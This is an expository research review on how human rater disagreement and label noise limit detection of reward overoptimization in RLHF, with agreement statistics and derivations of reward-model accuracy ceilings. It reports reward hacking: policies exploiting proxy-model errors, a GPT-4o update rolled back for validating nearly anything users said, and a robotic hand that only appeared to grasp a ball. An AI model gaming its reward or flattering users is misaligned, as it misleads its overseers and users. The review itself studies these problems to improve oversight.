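# Human label noise and rater disagreement as limits on detecting reward overoptimization

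## How overoptimization is measured and where rater noise enters

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model gets worse by human judgment while its score on an automatic stand-in for that judgment keeps rising. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Raters compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its responses score highly. Because the reward model only approximates what raters prefer, this training improves the responses at first, but later the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this as an example of the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

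To detect overoptimization, developers need a measure of true quality, and for most uses of language models the best one they have is more human judgment. Two people who compare the same two responses choose differently in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. This disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy and increases the number of judgments needed to detect when quality peaks and starts to fall.

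Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model scores better even on new prompts, but the score itself is faulty. Lambert's production example is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model had begun to validate nearly anything users told it. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and testers in A/B comparisons had preferred it, but expert testers had said it felt off.

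### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Raters supply choices, not numbers, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

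Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the model to train game-playing and simulated robotic agents from comparisons of short video clips. The paper likened the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

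Training uses the rule to fit scores to the raters' recorded choices. For each pair, the reward model's two scores imply a probability for the rater's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lowering the loss pushes the scores apart in the direction of the recorded choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general instructions, using rankings from about 40 contractors, who each ranked four to nine responses at a time. Much of the later work on overoptimization used the setup of the resulting models, called InstructGPT.

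### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no further training, and a larger n means harder optimization. The alternative is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, which repeatedly changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, and a weaker penalty lets the policy drift further.

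Researchers measure that drift with the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, researchers have long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 nats at n = 8, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Because the KL divergence grows very slowly with n, best-of-n suits light optimization. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

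Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats) but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. This probably holds for paragraphs of free text at moderate n, and less well for one-word answers.

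### The simulated experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to trace the whole rise and fall of true quality for reward models of many sizes. They decided against human raters because of the cost. Accurately estimating how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's takes many labels, and the small effects they were interested in required even more. They also needed such an estimate at many points to fit a scaling law.

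Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, however narrow the margin. They also tried sampling the labels at random, but the results were noisier. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards along the way.

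A gold model also saves human rating work. To estimate the result of best-of-n for many values of n at once, Gao and colleagues drew one large pool of responses per prompt and averaged over all subsets of each size. This method needs a true score for nearly every response in the pool. A gold model can compute those scores, whereas human raters would have to read each of those responses.

For best-of-n, gold reward followed a simple law. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's reward to zero. Then

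R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a is the initial rate of improvement and b governs how fast the improvement decays. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n up to 60,000, so the fit at high optimization was a real prediction.

The slope of R is a − 2b·d, so R peaks at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward is a²/(4b). (One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) Beyond the peak the gain shrinks, and it reaches zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

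Rewriting the law as R(d) = a²/(4b) − b(d − a/(2b))² shows that reward falls slowly just past the peak. A policy that overshoots the peak by half, measured in d, loses only a quarter of the gain. If a proxy's peak lies at 4 nats, or about n = 150, the policy doesn't lose that quarter until 9 nats, or about n = 22,000. An experiment with a modest range of n would therefore have to detect an even smaller decline.

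Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), which peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so KL divergence can be used to compare amounts of optimization within one method but not between the two.

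Even when gold scores replace raters, the curve appears only in averages. Gao and colleagues printed the answers that the 12-million-parameter proxy picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a definition of a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose throughout. A study with human raters would therefore need many prompts even if its raters never disagreed.

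Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. When responses are selected for a high proxy score, the share of the proxy gain that is also a gain in gold score is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real. Noise of this kind therefore slows the rise in gold score but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Rater error may not reach the proxy as independent noise, so the effect of label noise on the peak gold score has to be tested by experiment.

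Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gold reward at the peak grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each extra label adds less than the one before. Like Gao and colleagues, they left the check against human preferences to future work.

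### Measures of disagreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two independent raters choose the same response. Stiennon and colleagues leave out cases where either rater is indifferent, and note that a rater who answers at random would still reach 50%. The rate of about 73% that they and Ouyang and colleagues measured is therefore only about 23 percentage points above chance.

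Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. With two options that each rater picks equally often, c is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The correction depends on how often raters pick each option. If both raters choose the response shown first 80% of the time, c is 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

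The flip rate is the probability that a label is the reverse of the correct one. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), a paper on training language models from noisy comparisons, uses the standard version, in which every true preference has the same small chance, below one half, of being reversed. These flips are uniform, meaning that they are equally likely whether the difference in quality is slight or obvious. Christiano and colleagues' reward model similarly assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a 5% flip rate, because people make some mistakes even in clear cases.

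Under the Bradley-Terry model, rater errors are concentrated in close comparisons. A rater who follows the model picks the worse response 27% of the time when the two rewards differ by 1, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from this model, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Flipping 33.6% of labels uniformly at random would produce the same overall error rate but many more errors on pairs where one response is clearly better.

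A more basic difficulty with human raters is that a flip rate assumes there is a correct answer. Agreement can be measured without one, so studies of people report agreement rates, while simulations report flip rates.

### Where the noise enters

Rater noise can enter through the labels that train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. They give an example, judged by several people, of two summaries of a post about wedding planning. One caught the gist but contained an inaccuracy, and the other was accurate but missed the gist. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. If only one rater had judged that pair, the training data would have shown a clear preference, with nearly even odds of it favoring either summary. This noise changes the reward model, and so may change how high true quality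 rises during optimization and the point at which it starts to fall.

Rater noise can also enter through the labels used to test the reward model. On summaries of news articles, the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two reward models matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while raters matched one another 66.9% of the time. Because these rates are so close, it is unclear how much of the model's shortfall comes from its own errors and how much from rater noise. These labels affect the policy only if developers use them to choose among reward models.

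Finally, noise enters the judgments that score the optimized policy, usually by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the policy's response to a reference response. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred their largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 with example prompts 71% of the time, give or take 4 points. That margin is small enough to show that InstructGPT is better, but it could easily hide a drop of 2 or 3 points between a policy at its peak and one optimized some way past it. Noise of this kind makes the peak harder to detect without shifting its location.

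Gao and colleagues' main experiment has no rater noise because one gold model labels the training pairs, labels the test pairs and scores the policy, and it gives the same response the same score every time. Their curves therefore show overoptimization as measured by a perfectly consistent judge. They also point out that raters may choose what only appears to serve their intent, a problem that consistency would not fix. Their example is a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If raters share such a mistake, it affects the training labels, the test labels and the final win rates, and collecting more labels does not average it out.

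## How often raters agree on which response is better

Most measured agreement rates are between 60% and 80%. Where a study falls in that range depends on how similar the responses are, who the raters are and how the researchers handle ties. An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. Some disagreements are mistakes that raters would correct on a second look, and others are differences in taste that would remain however careful the raters were.

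### Agreement on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected their raters with unusual care. The researchers had raters judge a shared set of comparisons, explained which summary they preferred and why, kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and fired the weakest as the project went on. On pairs of summaries from a single small model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference could be chance, and it would be odd if hired raters really agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other. Across the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time.

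Agreement varied a lot with the pair being compared. The least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and the most proficient about 85% of the time on the easiest. The hardest pairs contained two summaries from one policy that reinforcement learning had already optimized. The easiest contained one summary written by a person and one from a model without that training. The range from 65% to 85% reflects both the raters' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. However, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, which suggests that difficulty accounts for most of the range. A study that directly compares two policies near the peak will mostly show its raters hard pairs.

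When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can bring out a detail that one person missed, but it can also lead one person to defer to another, so the 95% does not estimate how often careful people would agree if they judged separately.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier project by several of the same researchers, with less control over the raters. People picked the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired raters only 46% of the time on summaries, and 38% of the time when the task was to choose the most positive continuation of a passage.

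The summarization model from that project mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters had checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, those raters shared a systematic error that a high agreement rate wouldn't reveal.

### Agreement on chat responses

Ouyang and colleagues studied a much wider range of tasks than summarization, yet their raters agreed about as often. Raters who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The test selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text, which may be why raters who passed it did not agree more often. The researchers also told raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which probably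 removed some of the comparisons they were most likely to disagree on.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response about 63% of the time on a sample of 320 comparisons. The company had picked crowdworkers for their writing quality, without filtering them on agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with broken web links.

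The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, became one of the most widely used public collections of comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 online workers to judge pairs from it. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Raters still disagree even when they are experts comparing output from newer models. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems, three to a pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, where there is less to check.

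*DramaGrow* (2026) had five raters compare 96 pairs of scripts for multi-episode dramas. They spent about five minutes on each judgment and could mark a pair as hard to distinguish. All five gave the same answer on 54 pairs. The full breakdown implies that two raters picked at random agreed 76% to 78% of the time.

Raters who pass a screening on easy cases can still disagree on ordinary ones. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used only raters who had judged at least nine of ten clear-cut comparisons correctly. On the real comparisons, each rater's average agreement with the others ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task.

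### How the counting changes the rate

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate by nearly 20 percentage points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. On the first part, two raters agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict, and 81% when the researchers left ties out. On the second part, the rates were 67% and 82%.

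The 81% agreement for the first part covers only pairs on which both raters saw a difference. Leaving out comparisons that at least one rater found too close to call cut the number of votes from 721 to 479. Agreement was also higher because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to the far weaker LLaMA-13B, which made some pairs easy to judge. The paper also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, but it used them to measure how often AI judges agreed with visitors, not how often visitors agreed with each other.

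Comparing a rater with a majority vote also changes the agreement rate. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared one human rater with the majority of three others and found 66% agreement. A majority vote is less noisy than one rater's judgment, so two individual raters would agree no more often than this. If raters judged independently, two individuals would agree between about 62% and 66% of the time. The rate would be about 62% if every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, and 66% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

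This agreement rate is low for a selected group, since Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. But both responses in each training pair came from the same small model, so many of the comparisons were probably close.

Comparisons of agreement rates are most misleading when they include data already filtered for agreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 pairs of responses judged by over 6,400 people. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is close to perfect agreement on a version of Cohen's kappa that treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. But three to five people had rated each pair, and the team kept only the three ratings closest to each other, then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart.

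The effect of such filtering is visible in HelpSteer2, the previous dataset in the series. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for its filtered preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the ratings that the filter had removed and reports 0.389. Filtering probably explains much of the gap, but the two figures use different rating scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect exactly.

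Correcting agreement rates for chance accounts for differences in the number of possible answers. The last column below uses the kappa formula and assumes that guessers pick every option equally often.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Expected from guessing | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: two raters, ties left out | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two screened raters | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
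| Ouyang and colleagues: two unscreened raters | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two researchers, best of four | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: rater and researcher, best of four summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| MT-Bench, first part: two raters, ties kept | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, first part: two raters, ties left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Anthropic: crowdworker and researcher | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
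| Wu: new worker and existing label | 56.1% | 50% | 0.12 |

After correcting for chance, raw agreement rates of 60%, 63% and 72% represent nearly the same level of agreement, a little under halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The experts who judged research reports agreed at a similar level, with an average kappa of 0.41. Crowdworkers with little guidance agree much less.

### Slips and unstable choices

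Some labels are wrong. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels in HH-RLHF against eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. In about 7% of the pairs, all eight models scored the rejected response higher. The team then had three new raters judge a sample of these pairs. Among the pairs where most of the new raters also disagreed with the original label, the team attributed 64% to simple mislabeling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original rater chose the response that suggested board games again.

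That 64% comes from cases that were already likely to be errors, so it doesn't apply to disagreement in general. Yeh and colleagues also looked at pairs on which their own three raters disagreed, and attributed only 2% of those to mislabeling. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for how helpful or harmless a response must be, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions with no objective answer, such as requests for travel tips. The samples were small, with 40 pairs from each of four groups, but the difference between 64% and 2% is large.

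Another way to look for correctable error is to take a majority vote. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common answer of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have helped if raters had been unanimous on some pairs and had chosen at random on the rest. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from pairs where most raters lean the same way and a minority differs, whether by mistake or by taste.

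Raters also change their own judgments over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about a user, ten participants repeated some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have changed from a slight preference to none.

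If judgments are independent, raters on average can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves when judging the same pair twice. Any gap between the two rates reflects lasting differences between people. If self-agreement on ordinary comparisons really is around 70%, most of the disagreement between raters could arise without any stable difference in taste. Testing this would require measuring both rates for the same raters on the same pairs, but widely used preference datasets rarely have one person judge the same item twice.

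The MT-Bench study provides indirect evidence that raters hold many of their choices weakly. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Those willing to change may have noticed a mistake, had no strong initial view or deferred to the model.

### Unclear questions and differences in taste

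Raters sometimes disagree because of what they are asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters first compared responses on a single scale that combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about the two qualities separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two raters can agree that one response is more useful and the other safer, but choose different responses because they weigh the two qualities differently. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

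Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of why raters disagree. They studied two datasets with several raters per pair: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000. Raters preferred opposite responses on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

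| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Refusals also caused disagreements, mainly in MultiPref. Raters differed over whether a model should refuse and over which of two refusals was better. One unclear prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other began to imitate the server's command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a rater cannot know which one the user meant.

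Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their method can't fully establish this, because they inferred the causes from the responses, and a visible difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's choice. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, their result fits with that of Yeh and colleagues, who used different data and had their raters explain their answers. Both studies found that slips account for a minority of disagreements between raters.

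### Whether disagreement is error

Developers often treat disagreement as a defect in the data. Wang and colleagues discard pairs with widely spread ratings on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Training and clearer instructions can remove some mistakes, but filtering is less certain to help. When Stiennon and colleagues left out low-confidence labels, their reward model became less accurate. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help either, so the noisier labels evidently still carried useful information.

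Others think the data should record disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the responses won majority approval. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent, which could be answered with 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. When a rater has to choose one of two acceptable answers, the label looks like a rejection of the other.

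The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had given the same number of approvals at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which forced choice hides. It can't show that their disagreements follow cultural or historical lines. Chua and colleagues base that claim on the participants' written reasons.

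Wu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about the explanations raters give for their choices. Fifty workers chose between two responses, then explained their choice on a new page. On a fifth of the trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. The workers did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences while answering.

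The experiment shows that people's explanations can be unreliable evidence of why they made a choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The new page showed only one response, with no label to reveal the swap, so workers had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice it. Some of their explanations also fit the response they had really chosen.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many labels reflect a preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Such answers are called "non-attitudes", and people give them out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms,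 where people score how harmful a prompt is, when the same person scored two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

Both datasets use scores for single items, which may be less stable than choices between two responses. Ziegler and colleagues had switched to comparisons because people struggled to give consistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their argument applies mainly to value-laden or unfamiliar questions, and they leave open how much unstable answers affect the models trained on them.

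Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers don't cancel out, and that ordinary noise models would miss this because they assume errors are scattered evenly around a true value. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

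Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether disagreement counts as error depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and a rater who departs from that judgment is then wrong. Raters may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may act as a representative body with some authority over how the model behaves. Low agreement is a warning sign if raters are applying the designers' judgment or reporting facts, but it is expected if they represent a divided population.

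Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, so they counted a rater's departure from it as an error. Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" largely to its crowdworkers, which makes its 63% agreement rate harder to interpret, because some mismatches may be legitimate differences over what helpfulness is. The same choice determines what "true quality" means in a study of overoptimization. If raters stand in for designers, true quality is the verdict the designers would reach after looking carefully, and disagreement obscures it. If raters represent users, true quality is the share of users who prefer a response, and a 60–40 split is part of what the study is trying to measure.

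## What rater agreement implies for reward-model accuracy

A reward model can match human raters more often than they match each other, because it can choose more consistently than they do. Where 80% of raters prefer one response, two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the favorite matches 80% of raters. Even so, researchers often treat the human agreement rate as the highest accuracy that a reward model can reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for example, calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels.

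In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) traced the claim that rater agreement limits model performance to published papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, and tested it by simulation. Two simulated raters labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one number attached to each item. A simple model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each rater. On 100 new items, averaged over 100 runs, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16 and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Because the two labels were equally common, those values correspond to raw agreement of about 58% and 67.5%.

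They then gave the raters different thresholds, made them more consistent, and hid from the model a variable that the raters used. A model with consistent predictions still beat the raters' agreement in 26 of 27 settings. It fell short only in the setting where the raters were most consistent, shared a threshold and relied most on the hidden variable. A model that falls short of human agreement does so because it is missing something that raters know.

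In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other. Four people labeled 168 images, and pairs of them gave the same label 57.6% of the time on average. The judge matched their majority label 67.9% of the time. A majority label is easier to match than one person's, but the judge's average weighted kappa with individual raters was still 0.56, compared with 0.53 between raters.

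### The range of possible ceilings

The agreement rate does limit accuracy, just less tightly than the common claim suggests. Let q be the share of raters who choose the more popular response in a pair, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, so it matches a single rater's label with probability q, the share of raters who prefer that response. A second rater matches that label with probability q² + (1 − q)², so the predictor's advantage is q − q² − (1 − q)² = (1 − q)(2q − 1). This is never negative. It is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75–25.

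In a real dataset, q varies from pair to pair, and the accuracy ceiling is the average of q. This ceiling is at least A, the agreement rate averaged over all pairs, because the best predictor does at least as well as a second rater on every pair.

For the upper limit, solve the agreement formula for q. A pair on which raters agree with probability a has q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This curve bends downward, so pairs with unequal agreement have a lower average q than pairs that all sit at the average agreement rate. Therefore

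A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

With 73% agreement, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. With 66% agreement, it is between 66% and 78%.

The lower end applies when raters are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. At 73% agreement, they would be unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on 54%. No predictor can beat chance on the random pairs, so the ceiling is 46% plus half of 54%, or 73%. The upper end applies when every pair is equally noisy, with raters splitting 84–16.

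Actual comparisons include pairs that split raters evenly and pairs on which they all agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example of each from the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Raters split 11–11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, and voted 22–0 for one of two summaries about dating a married man.

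Locating a dataset between the two ends requires at least four judgments per pair. Three are not enough because, with two options, the share of pairs on which three raters are unanimous is (3A − 1)/2 whatever the mix of pairs. The 57.8% unanimity in the study of research reports therefore gives no information beyond its 71.4% agreement rate.

Stiennon and colleagues supply a fourth judgment because they compared the majority vote of three raters with a researcher's judgment. Voting raised agreement from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if every pair were equally noisy, so their data seem to lie near the upper end.

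If researchers and raters judge alike and both rates are exact, the ceiling for single labels on those pairs is between about 80% and 83%. But the rates are not exact, and if the true rate after voting were 75%, only 2 points lower, the bottom of that range would fall to 76%. The pairs with enough shared labels may also differ from the rest of the dataset.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Comparing studies of people with simulations means converting agreement rates into flip rates. Suppose that flips are uniform, with rate e, and that raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A = (1 − e)² + e², and

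e = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2

The flip rate is one minus the upper limit on the ceiling.

| Agreement rate | Ceiling if pairs are unanimous or coin flips | Ceiling if all pairs are equally noisy | Flip rate if all pairs are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 0.28 |
| 63% | 63% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 66% | 66% | 78% | 0.22 |
| 73% | 73% | 84% | 0.16 |
| 77% | 77% | 87% | 0.13 |
| 81% | 81% | 89% | 0.11 |

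Under uniform flips, 73% agreement between two raters implies that each flips about 16% of labels, not 27%, because a slip by either rater can cause a disagreement. If noise varies between pairs, the average chance that a label goes against the more popular response can range from 16% to 27%.

Agreement with a majority vote needs a different conversion to e than agreement between two raters. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that one rater matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. Under uniform flips, the majority is correct with probability m = (1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)², and a separate rater agrees with it with probability (1 − e)m + e(1 − m). Setting this to 0.66 gives e ≈ 0.26. Treating the 66% as agreement between two individuals would give e ≈ 0.22 and incorrectly raise the top of the ceiling range from 74% to 78%.

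Counting a rater's own vote as part of the majority causes a larger error. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five raters compare AI-generated graphic designs, estimates how often one rater matches the majority of the other four. It uses the average share of the five who voted for the winning design, which is 0.741. Five raters guessing at random would still average 0.69, because some design always wins, so 0.741 represents much less agreement than it seems to.

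*TASTE* also treats any model accuracy above 0.78 as a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. That cutoff looks too low. If every pair were equally noisy, an average of 0.741 would mean that raters in general split about 69–31. A perfect predictor would then match the majority of a five-person panel 82% of the time, even without leaked test data.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity by dividing each item's raters into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to score the model. If the model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper's rule is to suspect an underestimated ceiling, leaked labels or mismatched procedures before concluding that the model is superhuman.

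### How noisy test labels shrink differences

Label noise also brings reward models' measured accuracies closer together. Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response with probability p, and a test label is wrong with probability e. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The measured accuracy gap between two reward models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.16, this factor is 0.68, so reward models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% measure as 77% and 70%. A developer who sees those scores might conclude that both models are mediocre and fairly similar, even though one makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

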